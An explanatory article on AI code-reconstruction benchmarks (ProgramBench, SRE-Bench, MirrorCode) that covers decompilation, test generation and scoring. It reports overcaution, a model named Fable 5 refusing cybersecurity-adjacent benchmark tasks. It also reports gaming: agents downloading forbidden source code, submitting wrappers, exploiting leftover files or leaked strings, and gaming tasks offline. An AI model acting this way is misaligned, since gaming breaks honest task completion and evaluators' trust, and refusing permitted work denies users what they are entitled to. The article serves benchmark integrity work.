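# AI reverse engineering of large programs: what code-reconstruction benchmarks measure

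## Source code, machine code and two ways to recover a program

Reverse engineering software means working out what a program does, and how, without the source code its programmers wrote. Security analysts do it to malware, and engineers do it to old systems that nobody can rebuild any more. Researchers now also use it to test AI systems in two ways. In one, the system runs a finished program and writes a new program that behaves the same way. In the other, it reads the machine code and has to show that it understands the program. Because of what a compiler does, a good score on one test implies fairly little about the other.

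### What a compiler throws away

Programmers write source code in a language such as C, Rust or Go. It contains names, comments, and a division into files and functions that reflects how its writers thought about the problem. A processor cannot run source code directly, so a compiler translates it into machine instructions, which are very small steps ("copy these four bytes", "jump if the last comparison came out greater"), and stores them in a file called a binary. Customers usually receive only the binary.

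*Extending Source Code Pre-Trained Language Models to Summarise Decompiled Binaries* (Al-Kaswan, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) describes source code as carrying two channels: an algorithmic channel, which determines what the processor does, and a natural-language channel of names, comments and layout, which explains the code's purpose to people. Processors need only the algorithmic channel, and compilation destroys most of the natural-language channel. Many developers then strip the binary, using a standard utility to delete the symbol table, which lists the name, type and location of each function and variable. Stripping makes files smaller and protects trade secrets, and is also useful to malware authors.

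Compilers also restructure code to make a program faster. They may copy a short function into every place that calls it, write out a loop as a straight run of instructions, or delete code that has no effect. Different source texts can produce identical instructions. *DIRE* (Lacomis, Yin and colleagues, 2019) shows two C loops, one written with "for" and the other with "while", that compile to the same machine code, so no tool can determine from that code alone which loop the programmer wrote.

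A small example, invented for illustration, makes the loss concrete. This C function adds a shipping fee to an order unless the order is large enough to ship free:

```c
/* Orders of 50 dollars or more ship free. Amounts in cents. */
int order_total(const struct order *o) {
    if (o->subtotal >= FREE_SHIPPING)
        return o->subtotal;
    return o->subtotal + o->shipping;
}
```

Suppose that an order is a record of three whole numbers, four bytes each: an order number, a subtotal and a shipping fee. Suppose also that another file sets FREE_SHIPPING to 5000. On an ordinary PC, an optimising compiler would produce about five instructions, which in outline do this:

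```
load     the 4 bytes at (address received) + 4
compare  them with 4999
jump     to the last line if they are greater
add      the 4 bytes at (address received) + 8
return   the result
```

The 5000 has become 4999, because for whole numbers "at least 5000" and "more than 4999" are the same test. The two return statements have merged into one. A decompiler, a tool that turns machine code back into approximate source code, would give something close to this for a stripped binary:

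```c
int FUN_00101139(long param_1) {
    int iVar1 = *(int *)(param_1 + 4);
    if (iVar1 < 5000)
        iVar1 = iVar1 + *(int *)(param_1 + 8);
    return iVar1;
}
```

This code is correct and keeps all the arithmetic, but the order appears only as an address and the function is named after its location in the file. Nothing indicates that 5000 means fifty dollars or that the rule concerns shipping. A reader has to work that out from the rest of the program, where the other functions look much the same.

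Real output tends to be worse. Al-Kaswan and colleagues ran the compiled version of a one-line open-source function through Ghidra, a free reverse-engineering toolkit from the US National Security Agency. The output was several times as long as the original, gave many of the variables the wrong types and missed the record structure altogether. *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (Chen, Lacomis and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a point with coordinates named x and y comes back as an unnamed array of two numbers. A reader who guesses that the array is a point still cannot tell which number is which, or whether the coordinates are Cartesian or polar.

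### How decompilers fill the gaps

A traditional decompiler works backwards from machine code in stages. It splits the raw bytes into instructions, translates them into an intermediate form that doesn't depend on the type of processor, and traces how values move and which jumps form loops or branches. Then it infers types from how the code uses each piece of memory, and prints C-like text. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026) traces decompilation to the 1960s and the staged design to the 1990s. It dates the modern neural approach, which treats decompilation as translation, to 2018.

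Neural tools can guess some of what the compiler removed. Chen and colleagues' system proposed the same variable name as the original developer 66.4% of the time, and the same type 75.8% of the time. It learns what programmers usually write in similar places and makes informed guesses, because the file no longer contains the original names.

Language models guess more freely, and over whole functions. Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of the field, warn that a model may write code that looks flawless but subtly changes what the original did. Traditional decompilers fail more visibly, leaving placeholders such as "undefined4" where their analysis was incomplete. Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026), in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, measured such changes by running original and decompiled functions on the same large sets of generated inputs. One function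 in their study maps an index to a position in a grid of six-column bands, the last of which is narrower. A model-based decompiler produced a clean version that passed all ten tests supplied with the function, but it used a single variable for both the fixed step of six and the width of the current band. None of the tests reached the last band, where the two differ, so they didn't expose the mistake. On the generated inputs, this version agreed with the original only 70% of the time, while Ghidra's uglier output agreed every time.

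Liu and colleagues used several models to polish Ghidra's output. On real-world functions, the strongest model raised the share that compiled from 75% to 90%, but the share that behaved like the original fell from 74% to 62%. Readable code that compiles is therefore weak evidence that the program has been recovered.

### Who reverse engineers, and why

Malware is the obvious case, because its makers do not publish their source code. Lacomis and colleagues cite the Torpig botnet, a network of hijacked computers with about 180,000 infections. Reverse engineering its code let responders predict which internet addresses the infected machines would contact next and redirect the machines to servers the responders controlled.

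Auditors do similar work on firmware, the software built into devices. *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025), a fact sheet from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, describes an analysis of three firmware versions from a hospital patient monitor. The analysts found a fixed internet address and a function that could leak patient data, and called it a backdoor. The security company Claroty examined the same device and argued that the design was insecure but that nothing was hidden, because the operator's manual lists that address as the one hospitals should use for their central monitoring system. The two disagreed about the purpose of the address, which is the kind of information that compilation removes.

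Even a program's owner may be unable to rebuild it from source code. In November 2017 Microsoft fixed a security flaw in its Equation Editor, a part of Office that had not changed since 2000. SecurityWeek reported that the repaired file was nearly identical to the old one, which would be very unlikely if Microsoft had corrected the source code and recompiled it. Kolsek (2017), in *Did Microsoft Just Manually Patch Their Equation Editor Executable?*, concluded that engineers had edited the machine code by hand. Some observers guessed that Microsoft had lost the source code, but this is unconfirmed.

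Another motive is compatibility. Making a new product work with an old one may require recovering a file format or protocol that the maker never documented. *REStack* (Kabir, Islam and Kamal, 2026) lists compatibility alongside malware analysis, the search for vulnerabilities, and the upkeep of legacy systems. The study collected 12,293 posts about reverse engineering from two question-and-answer sites. About a third concerned games, puzzles and training exercises, and nearly a quarter memory, firmware and hardware. One post in five never received an answer, which suggests that the work is specialised.

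### Querying a program and reading it

In behavioural reconstruction, an agent runs a program, observes its outputs, and writes its own code until the outputs match. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) presents 200 such tasks, each supplying a program and its user documentation. File permissions allow the agent to run the program but not to read it, so the agent cannot decompile it. The replacement may use any language and any algorithm. According to Yang and colleagues, decompilation aims to recover the original implementation, while their benchmark accepts any code with the same input-output behaviour.

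Binary analysis starts from a program's machine instructions and has to recover what they mean. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) presents SRE-Bench, a benchmark of large and often deliberately protected programs. It gives an agent the binary, Ghidra, a debugger and other standard tools. The agent can also run most of the programs, but running them is not enough to solve the tasks.

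One of the SRE-Bench targets shows where the two skills differ. It is a text-based dungeon game with twenty floors, combat, spells, shops, quests and a player's manual. It also contains six hidden behaviours that do not occur in ordinary play, are not described in the manual, and produce no message or sound when triggered. To score, the agent submits a list of moves, and a checker replays them and records which hidden behaviours they trigger.

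Imagine an agent that rebuilt this game by playing it. It might get the combat, spells and shops right, pass every test that someone had drawn from normal play, and still miss all six. More playing would not help much. If a trigger depends on one particular 32-bit number, there are about 4.3 billion candidates, and trying them at a thousand a second takes fifty days. For a 64-bit number it takes more than 500 million years. In the machine code, by contrast, the number may sit in a single comparison, as 4999 does in the example above. (Spence and colleagues disguise such values and plant decoys, so their agents have to work harder than that.)

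jq, a popular command-line tool for processing structured data, is one of the ProgramBench targets. Its documentation states what it is for and which options it accepts, so an agent can rebuild much of jq without reading any machine instructions. The hard part is writing a whole working program and getting many small details of its output right. Finding all six triggers in the dungeon game would not show that an agent can do this, because the agent needs to understand only the code that bears on the triggers and can ignore most of the game's roughly 20,000 lines.

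Rare conditions also matter outside puzzles. CISA's *Closing the Software Understanding Gap* (2025), written with three US defence bodies, describes twelve F-22 fighters flying from Hawaii to Japan in 2007. As they crossed the International Date Line, an on-board computer crashed, and the aircraft lost navigation, fuel and communication systems. Someone building a replacement program by watching ordinary flights would not have learned that the fault existed and would have had no reason to reproduce it.

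### Agents, scaffolds and token budgets

Both kinds of test evaluate an agent, which is a language model that works in steps. It issues a command, receives the result and chooses the next command. The software around the model, called the scaffold, keeps this loop going by passing commands to a computer and returning the output. A scaffold can also add memory, special tools or several copies of the model, so the same model can score differently in different scaffolds. Yang and colleagues used a deliberately simple scaffold called mini-SWE-agent, as did Spence and colleagues when they compared publicly available models.

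Models read and write text in tokens, pieces of roughly a word or less, and providers charge by the token. A token budget caps how many an agent may spend on a task. Many benchmarks impose the cap indirectly, as a limit on money, steps or time. When the cap is tight, a failure may be due as much to the cap as to the model's ability. Yang and colleagues allowed 1,000 steps and six hours per program, while Spence and colleagues allowed 500 steps and six hours in their public comparison. Spence and colleagues also did a second set of runs without these caps. Those 16,768 attempts used 2.37 billion output tokens at a cost equivalent to about $566,000, or about 141,000 output tokens and $34 per attempt.

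### What bug-fixing tests leave out

For some time, the best-known tests of coding agents have been SWE-bench and its variants. Their tasks come from GitHub, the main public host for open-source code, and each pairs a reported problem with the change that resolved it. The agent receives the existing codebase and a description of the bug or missing feature, and has to fix or add it. This is useful work to measure, but the developers have already chosen the language, divided the program into parts and decided how it stores its data. The agent needs to understand only enough of that to make a local change.

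Some earlier benchmarks required more code. Commit0, which Yang and colleagues discuss as a forerunner, removes the contents of the functions in 54 Python libraries and has the model fill them in. The function headings remain, however, and they preserve most of the design. The bug-fixing tasks also supply the source code, so they don't test whether a model can read binaries. They describe the wanted change in words, whereas an agent in ProgramBench has to discover much of the specification by running the program and deciding what to try next.

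## How a rebuilt program is graded, and how grading goes wrong

Graders test a rebuilt program much as the agent studied the original, by trying inputs. They run both programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Comparing source code would not help, because ProgramBench accepts any language and any algorithm. Alan Turing's results from the 1930s also imply that no procedure can determine, for every pair of programs, whether the two always behave alike.

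### What a pass and a failure prove

Programmers call this differential testing. Wayne (2026) explains in *NYC, New Webinar, Differential Testing* that a single disagreement proves that two deterministic programs differ, while agreement only raises confidence that they are the same. Certainty would require trying every possible input, and even a program that reads one line of twenty ordinary keyboard characters has more than 10^39 of them. Sampling still works because programs send large groups of inputs through the same code. Mistakes go undetected where a group is small and no test falls in it, as with the last band of Liu and colleagues' grid function.

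*TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, uses the term "witness" for a test that exposes a mistake of this kind in a solution that passed the whole official suite. An auditor can check a suspected witness against a rebuilt program by running the original, whereas in a bug-fixing benchmark the auditor has to argue from a written description about what the right behaviour was.

A failed test shows that the outputs differ for one input, but not how much the difference matters. A missing space in a help message and a corrupted file can each fail one test. The test itself may also be wrong. *CodeAssay* (2026), a benchmark of code generation, regraded 1,890 stored programs after an audit and repair of its tests. The results changed for 170 of them (9%), with 83 going from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports an audit of 34 tasks sampled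 from a collection that draws on 29 benchmarks. An automated workflow flagged 14 of the tasks as faulty, and human reviewers confirmed 12 of those. Some of the faulty tasks rejected their own correct reference solutions.

Rebuilding tasks avoid one common source of such errors because the expected output comes from the reference program, not from someone's description of it. Randomness is still a problem. In Wayne's example, the original program answers a request and the new version times out, but both answer when the request is repeated. Those two tries aren't enough to tell whether the programs differ, because the original might occasionally time out too. Yang and colleagues therefore run every test against the reference program several times and discard any test it doesn't pass every time. They do not grade speed or memory use, so a replacement could run many times slower than the original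 and still get full marks.

### How ProgramBench writes its tests

Most open-source projects do not come with tests that can grade a rebuilt program. Of the 200 programs in ProgramBench, 141 have some tests, but nearly all of these call functions inside the source code, so they would not work on a replacement written in another language with different functions. Yang and colleagues needed tests that check only a program's inputs and outputs, and they had a model write most of them.

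An agent (Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the mini-SWE-agent scaffold) first compiles the program. An agent then explores the program with access to its source code, documentation and existing tests, which is far more than the agents under evaluation will get. It writes tests that run the program with particular inputs and check the printed output, the exit code (a number indicating success or failure) or the files produced. One test for DuckDB, a database, creates a table in which Alice has the value 100 and Bob has 200, asks for everyone above 150, and checks that the answer includes Bob but not Alice. Where a project already has usable tests of this kind, the agent adopts them, and these make up about a fifth of the total.

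As it works, the agent measures line coverage, the share of the program's source lines that run at least once during the tests, then writes new tests to reach the lines that no test has run. When Yang and colleagues asked for a complete suite in a single prompt, they got about 28 tests per program, and six specialised prompts produced about 52. Repeatedly adding tests for unreached lines produced a median of 750.

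Many tests written this way check very little. Automatic rules, 21 in all, flag weak tests, such as those that only confirm that the program exited without an error, accept either of two answers, or look for text so short that it could turn up by accident. The agent must revise the flagged tests. At the end, the pipeline runs every test against the reference program and a trivially wrong dummy program. It throws out tests that the reference fails, since those misdescribe the program, and tests that the dummy passes. This leaves 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program and a range of 224 to 14,645.

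In a sample of 100 programs, Yang and colleagues found that their generated tests ran 79.7% of the source lines on average, against 56.8% for the developers' own tests. This comparison slightly overstates the generated tests' advantage, because many developers had never tried to test the whole program from outside. On twelve projects whose developers maintain tests of that kind, the generated tests averaged 62% and the developers' 66%. The generated tests trailed by more than ten percentage points on Doxygen, FFmpeg, lazygit and Typst. On Doxygen, which produces documentation from source code, they ran only 13% of the lines.

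A test suite can have high coverage and still be weak. In the shipping function from the previous section, orders of 50 dollars or more ship free. Two tests, one with an order of 30 dollars and one with an order of 80 dollars, would run every line. But a replacement that wrongly charged for shipping on an order of exactly 50 dollars would pass both.

The dummy program shows whether the tests reject anything at all. On average, it passed 18.5% of a program's tests without the quality rules and 3.7% with them. The final clean-up removed the tests it still passed. Four leading models also scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the stricter tests, but their ranking stayed the same.

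But a test that a dummy program fails can still pass a replacement that doesn't do the real work. One test for zstd, a compression tool, has the program compress some random data and verify the result, then damages one byte and has the program verify it again. The test checks only the exit codes. A replacement that stored the data uncompressed with a checksum would pass, so other tests in the suite have to catch it.

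A more demanding check is to plant faults. The tester makes many copies of a correct program, introduces one small error into each, and counts how many of the faulty copies the tests catch. *CodeAssay* reports this "mutation score" rather than coverage, because coverage correlates only weakly with a suite's ability to find errors. *TestSuiteBench* (Vechev, 2026) applied the method to test suites that agents had written for 165 applications, using an average of 74 faulty copies per application. Even the leading agents' suites caught fewer than 60% of the faults. Programs that agents wrote from the same specifications passed 82% of the reference tests, so the agents seem to have been better at writing programs than at testing them.

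It is unclear how far this applies to ProgramBench. Vechev's agents worked from a written specification, whereas the ProgramBench test writer could read the source code, run the program and see which lines its tests had missed, so its suites may well be stronger. But Yang and colleagues assessed the suites by coverage and by the dummy, and neither measures how many subtle errors the tests fail to catch.

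### The arithmetic of passing every test

ProgramBench counts a task as resolved only if the replacement passes every test. If a replacement has the same chance *p* of passing each of *n* tests, and the results are independent, its chance of passing all of them is *p*^*n*. The table applies this formula to the smallest, median and largest suites in ProgramBench.

| Chance of passing each test | All of 224 tests | All of 770 tests | All of 14,645 tests |
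|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 11% | 0.04% | practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 80% | 46% | practically 0 |
| 99.99% | 98% | 93% | 23% |
| 99.999% | 99.8% | 99% | 86% |

If a replacement has an independent 99% chance of passing each of 770 tests, it will fail about eight on average. That is well above the 95% pass rate that ProgramBench calls "almost resolved", but the chance of passing every test is only about 1 in 2,300. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises that chance to 46%, and cutting it to 0.01% raises it to 93%. A model can therefore score zero even when its replacements are nearly right, and a fairly small improvement can raise its score sharply.

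Real tests exercise shared code, so their results are not independent. One bug in how a program prints numbers can make fifty tests fail, and fixing it recovers all fifty. Suppose the 770 tests fall into 77 groups of ten, and each group passes or fails as a block with a 99.9% chance of passing. The chance of a perfect score is then 93%, compared with 46% if all 770 tests were independent and each had the same 99.9% chance.

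Tests also vary in difficulty, which has the opposite effect. If 760 of the tests are certain to pass and the other ten each have an independent 50% chance, the average pass rate is above 99%, but the chance of passing everything is about one in a thousand. That is several times lower than if the same difficulty were spread evenly. A few uncertain tests can therefore make a perfect score unlikely, and the formula alone can't convert an average pass rate into a resolved rate.

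People disagree about whether this is a good way to score. In the discussion under *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* (2026), a critical post on an online forum, one commenter argued that the threshold merely makes the benchmark look harder, and that the full distribution of pass rates would be more informative. Yang and colleagues publish that distribution, but they defend the strict measure because one failed test may reveal a fundamental flaw. They recommend using the share of tests passed only to compare models. That share is not the percentage of features that work, because a suite may contain a hundred tests for one feature and three for another.

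### Several attempts at one task

Agents behave somewhat randomly, so the same model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, this chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. In practice *p* is unknown, and the usual method is to make *n* attempts, count the *c* that succeed, and calculate:

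```
pass@k = 1 - C(n - c, k) / C(n, k)
```

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. With three successes in ten attempts, for example, 35 of the 210 possible choices of four attempts contain only failures. Pass@4 is therefore 1 − 35/210, or about 83%, although a single attempt succeeds only 30% of the time.

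How much a model gains from extra attempts depends on how its successes are spread across tasks. If two models each succeed on half of all attempts, one that always solves the same half of the tasks and never the others has a pass@4 of 50%, whereas one with an even chance on every task has a pass@4 of 94%.

Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise the successful attempt. An analyst with four conflicting accounts of a piece of malware has no answer key to check them against, as a benchmark does. Spence and colleagues' best result was 99.2% on pass@4, from OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra running without a budget cap, but they caution that picking out the right candidate is a significant challenge.

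### Cheating, and what benchmark builders do about it

The programs in ProgramBench are public, so the quickest way to rebuild one is to download its source code. Yang and colleagues forbade this in the instructions and then, in a side experiment, gave four models internet access. Nine language models from three companies read the record of each run and voted on whether the agent had cheated. A majority flagged 20% to 36% of the tasks for three of the models and 1% for the weakest, GPT 5 mini. In most violations, the agent looked up the source code, sometimes by copying the project from GitHub and sometimes by installing it through a package manager, which fetches software automatically. A few agents tried submitting a thin wrapper around the original program.

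These rates are rough, because the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks for the three models with high rates. In one case, the agent was rebuilding a small Rust program called handlr. It read the source code of third-party libraries that handlr uses, which were stored on the machine, but did not read handlr's own code. Five judges called that cheating and four did not. People might well have split the same way, since programmers read library code all the time.

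Yang and colleagues gave up on policing internet use and cut off network access. In Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2*, an interview recorded soon after the release, lead author John Yang conceded that the internet has legitimate uses, such as consulting a language manual. He said the team accepted that loss because they wanted any improvement in scores to be beyond doubt. He also wants anyone who submits a result to publish the full record of the agent's actions. On SWE-bench, such records had allowed outsiders to notice that some models were looking at a later version of the project, in which the developers had already fixed the bug.

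Other leaks came from the test environment. At first the team built each program inside the agent's container (an isolated virtual workspace) and then had a model delete the source code. The model often missed caches and half-built files, which agents later found. The team now builds the program elsewhere and copies in only the finished file, its documentation and some sample data. Before grading, the team deletes any copy of the original program from the submission.

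The research group Epoch AI developed MirrorCode, a rebuilding benchmark, with the evaluation organisation METR. Agents can see some of the tests, so an agent could write a program that stores the expected answers and looks them up. To prevent this, Epoch AI holds back an average of 34% of the tests and counts a task as solved only if the replacement passes those too. It moves the finished code to a separate environment that does not contain the original program, and scores it out of the agent's reach. It also ran trials in which it told agents to cheat, and none succeeded. This is good evidence that the obvious tricks fail, though a more capable model might find others.

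While building SRE-Bench, Spence and colleagues similarly ran Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-6-Astra as agents on unfinished tasks with the real grader, and fixed every shortcut that earned points. In one early build, the internal name of a hidden behaviour remained in the binary as readable text. An agent found the name with a text search and used it to locate the trigger without analysing the program. Spence and colleagues removed the name and added a check that blocks any build with a similar leak.

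### Are the tests fair?

One concern is that an accurate test might check behaviour that no agent could reasonably discover. Yang and colleagues argue that, strictly speaking, this cannot happen, because the agent can run the reference program with any input, including those in the tests. They also audited all 200 tasks and found no test that used an undocumented option. They found only five programs whose output might depend on details such as rounding, and the tests did not check those details. MirrorCode's makers instead vetted their early programs by hand and kept those that seemed feasible for a human engineer. Yang and colleagues rejected that approach because people disagree about which details of a program's behaviour matter, such as the eighth decimal place, which is essential only in some applications.

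*Is ProgramBench Impossible?* gives a counterexample from the task of rebuilding seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences. According to the post, the tests use two commands that appear nowhere in the material the agent receives, one for finding runs of a repeated letter and one for counting short patterns. The agent that wrote the tests had seen both commands in the source code. An agent that can only run seqtk would have to guess that they exist or remember the program from its training data. If the post is right, the audit missed at least this case, and under all-or-nothing scoring an agent that leaves out either command fails the whole task.

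A commenter in the same discussion made a weaker argument that the benchmark is broken, noting that the files for one task list 79 tests, about a tenth of its total, as ignored because the reference program fails them. Those tests do not count towards the score, so the filter is working as intended. They do suggest that the test-writing agent is wrong about the program fairly often.

Another commenter proposed replacing the fixed suite with a second model that sees both programs' source code and searches for an input on which they differ. The agent would start with all the test cases in view, so it would learn of seqtk's hidden commands from the tests that use them. The agent and the second model would then take turns until the search failed or the agent ran out of attempts. This would find small differences that a fixed suite misses, but the score would depend on how good the second model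 is at finding them.

In the Snorkel AI interview, John Yang responded to this sort of criticism by recalling that people had also called SWE-bench impossible when it came out. He said the scepticism was healthy and that he was sure the team would get some things wrong.

The most organised criticism comes from Vetto, a company that audited the original dataset and then built *ProgramBench Vetted*, a set of 50 replacement tasks in the same format. Vetto lists four kinds of problem: duplicated tests, poor environments, openings for cheating, and unfairness. The company sells tasks of this kind, so it has a commercial interest in finding the free ones defective, but the faults it lists are plausible and would affect the scores in different ways.

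Duplicated tests distort partial scores. If a suite checks one easy behaviour 91 times and nine hard ones once each, an agent that manages only the easy one scores 91%. Duplicates matter much less for the resolved rate, because a program that gets a behaviour right usually passes every copy of the test. Leaks in the environment, such as leftover source files, make agents look better than they are. Unfair tests make them look worse, especially on the resolved rate. A reader who knows only that a benchmark has defects therefore can't tell whether its scores are too high or too low.

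Vetto's process involves more checking at each stage. Five models write tests for each program in up to fifteen attempts, which should cover behaviour that a single model would miss. A later step merges tests that repeat one another, so that the extra attempts do not multiply the credit for the same behaviour. Some agents then look for leaks and weak tests, others fix them, and others try to cheat. People choose the programs, settle ambiguous cases and make the final decision on each task. Language models still do most of the work, as they did for the original, and the procedure does not rule out blind spots that they share.

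Yang and colleagues do not appear to have answered Vetto in public. Their co-author Ofir Press (2026) did answer a different objection, that models have already seen these public programs in training. Press replied that models had not memorised the answers, since their scores at launch were near zero.

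## ProgramBench: rebuilding 200 programs from their behaviour

An agent starts a ProgramBench task with an execute-only program and its documentation, and has no internet access. Some tasks also include sample files that the agent could not reasonably make itself, such as images. The agent must submit source code, in any language, and a build script. It has 20 processor cores and 60 gigabytes of memory, and it decides when to submit within a limit of 1,000 steps and six hours. The grader builds the new program and runs the hidden tests only after submission, so the agent cannot use its score to improve its code.

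Execute-only access rules out decompilers and even utilities that list the readable text inside a file, because both have to read the file. ProgramBench's official website, *Can language models rebuild programs from scratch?* (2026), explains that the team wanted to measure how well models build programs, and that stitching together pieces of decompiled code is a different skill.

The documentation won't settle every question an agent has when rebuilding jq, so the agent has to experiment with the original program. For example, it may need to find out whether jq prints 1.0 as 1.0 or 1, how it handles a record that contains the same key twice, and which exit code it returns for a damaged input file. The agent can settle each of these with one command. Yang and colleagues compare the process to a developer asking a product manager what should happen when a user runs a command with a certain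 option. The original program's behaviour is correct by definition, but the agent observes it only for the inputs it thinks to try.

### The programs

The 200 programs are open-source projects from GitHub, nearly all written in Rust, Go, C or C++. The median project has 8,635 lines of code, 50 code files, 22 contributors and a history of about eight years. The smallest has 212 lines and the largest 2.7 million.

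Some of the programs are novelties, such as a penguin-themed version of the network tool ping and an imitation of the falling characters in the film The Matrix. Others are among the most widely used in the world, including the video and audio converter FFmpeg, the database SQLite, and the PHP interpreter, which runs the code behind many websites. The list also includes GROMACS, which simulates molecules. Most of the rest are everyday command-line tools for searching files, reformatting data or tracking changes to code.

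Each program counts equally towards the score. Since half the programs have fewer than about 8,600 lines, a model could resolve 50% of the benchmark without rebuilding a large one.

### The launch results

Yang and colleagues, a team led from Meta, published their first results on 6 May 2026. They tested nine models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and none resolved any of the tasks. The table shows the share of tasks each model almost resolved, along with the average number of model calls and average cost per task.

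| Model | Almost resolved | Calls per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.0% | 93 | $3.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5% | 260 | $11.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 475 | $27.09 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 124 | $0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 94 | $1.51 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 89 | $0.33 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0% | 16 | $0.33 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 0% | 18 | $0.04 |
| GPT 5 mini | 0% | 15 | $0.03 |

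Opus 4.7's 3% amounts to six programs. Spending more did not reliably improve results. Sonnet 4.6 cost seven times as much per task as Opus 4.7 but had about half as many "almost resolved" programs. But the models that cost very little per task all scored zero, even on this more lenient measure.

The same programs tended to be easy or hard for every model, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that the difficulty comes from the programs rather than from particular models. Scores were higher on simple utilities such as gron (which splits JSON data into lines that are easy to search), fzf (which narrows down a list as the user types) and nnn (a file manager). The models could not rebuild FFmpeg, the PHP interpreter, Typst or ast-grep.

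Size accounts for some of this. Excluding third-party code, FFmpeg has about 486,000 lines and PHP about 278,000. Typst has only about 56,000, but it is a typesetting system with its own markup language, so a replacement has to interpret that language and lay out pages before it can produce much correct output. ast-grep searches code by its grammatical structure, which requires a parser for each programming language it supports, and an agent with no internet access can't download those parsers.

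### How the agents worked

Yang and colleagues sorted the agents' actions into types by matching keywords in their commands, and report the breakdown for four of the models. Writing code made up the largest share, from 37.5% of actions for Sonnet 4.6 to 48.7% for Opus 4.7. Probing the original program came second, from 22.6% for Opus 4.7 to 34.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Reading files made up 13% to 16%.

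The model with the best results used the smallest share of its actions to probe the program it was copying. That share is a weak measure of probing, because one command can try one input or fifty, and the share doesn't measure how well the agent chose them.

The models also spread their work out differently. The Claude models alternated between probing and writing until the end. GPT 5.4 did nearly everything within its first 30 turns, and in its median run a single turn produced at least 96% of the finished code. That figure was 67% for Opus 4.7, 53% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 44% for Sonnet 4.6. In 39.5% of GPT 5.4's runs, the agent never modified an existing file, so any errors in the first draft remained. Sonnet 4.6 made an average of 18 modifications per run.

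Few runs reached the time or step limit. Of the 1,800 runs, 98.1% ended when the agent submitted its work, 1.9% ran out of time, and one reached 1,000 steps. Opus 4.6 ran out of time more often, using its full six hours on 29 of its 200 tasks. Yang and colleagues conclude that the limits did not artificially hold the models back.

That seems right for most of the nine models, but the agents hadn't necessarily done all they could. They still had time, steps and a working copy of the original to compare against when they submitted programs that went on to fail hidden tests. They either didn't notice the remaining differences or didn't look for them, and a larger budget doesn't help an agent that stops too early.

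### How scores rose

The first complete success came within a week. On 12 May, Kilian Lieret, one of the benchmark's creators, announced in the post *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had resolved one task at each of two settings for how much the model reasons, "high" and "xhigh". The agent wrote its replacement program in C in one run and in Python in the other.

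On the official leaderboard of 11 May, the setting made a large difference. GPT-5.5 almost resolved 1.5% of tasks at its default setting, 5% at high and 13.5% at xhigh, all in the same simple scaffold. Opus 4.7 rose from 3% at its default to 4.5% at xhigh. Yang and colleagues ran all nine launch models at their vendors' defaults, so the launch scores probably understate what some of those models could do.

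Several later scores come from Vals AI, a company that runs its own tests and keeps a separate leaderboard. Its scores are not interchangeable with the official ones. It runs the newer Claude models at maximum effort, and when one refuses a request, another Claude model answers instead.

That second practice makes the results harder to interpret. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's June model, Fable 5, a score of 2%, or four of the 200 tasks. But according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch, the older Opus 4.8 had to step in on every ProgramBench task. Fable 5 often refused requests that touched on cybersecurity, and copying the behaviour of a compiled program was presumably close enough to trigger a refusal. The 2% is therefore at least partly, and perhaps mostly, Opus 4.8's score.

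Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a score of 7%, or 14 tasks, for the September model, with a margin of error of ±1.8 percentage points, and ranks it third of 66. Vals AI again used fallback models, this time Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, so this may also be a joint score. This matters more if the fallback models take over often within a task. When Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 on ProgramBench in an experiment with teams of agents, a fallback model supplied at least one turn in 72% of runs but less than 1% of all turns.

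| Date (2026) | Model | Leaderboard | Resolved | Almost resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Claude Opus 4.7 | Official | 0% | 3.0% |
| 11 May | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Official | 0.5% | 13.5% |
| June | Claude Fable 5, with fallback | Vals AI | 2.0% | not given |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1, with fallback | Vals AI | 7.0% | not given |

Aggregator sites list much higher figures for newer models: about 19% resolved for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and 70.5% almost resolved for Claude Opus 5.5 in October. These figures are second-hand and deserve less weight than those in the table. Because they are for different models, they also don't show the gap between resolved and almost resolved for either one. If the 19% figure is roughly right, the best resolved rate rose from zero to nearly one task in five in about six months.

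Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports a third measure, the average share of hidden tests passed. This was 87.6% for Fable 5.1, 86.3% for Fable 5 and 85.4% for Opus 5. These averages cover only 166 of the 200 tasks, for a reason explained below that also affects the resolved rate. Anthropic also removed the six-hour limit. When the benchmark launched, agents never filled their context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, but some of Fable 5.1's runs filled a window of a million tokens. Time limits that made little difference to the launch models may therefore hold back the newer ones, which work for longer.

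Higher scores also make it more important to check how an agent got them, since a task counts as resolved only if the agent did not cheat. Snorkel AI (2026), discussing its own benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench, notes that the ProgramBench team has since described agents gaming the tasks even without internet access.

### Why near misses are so common

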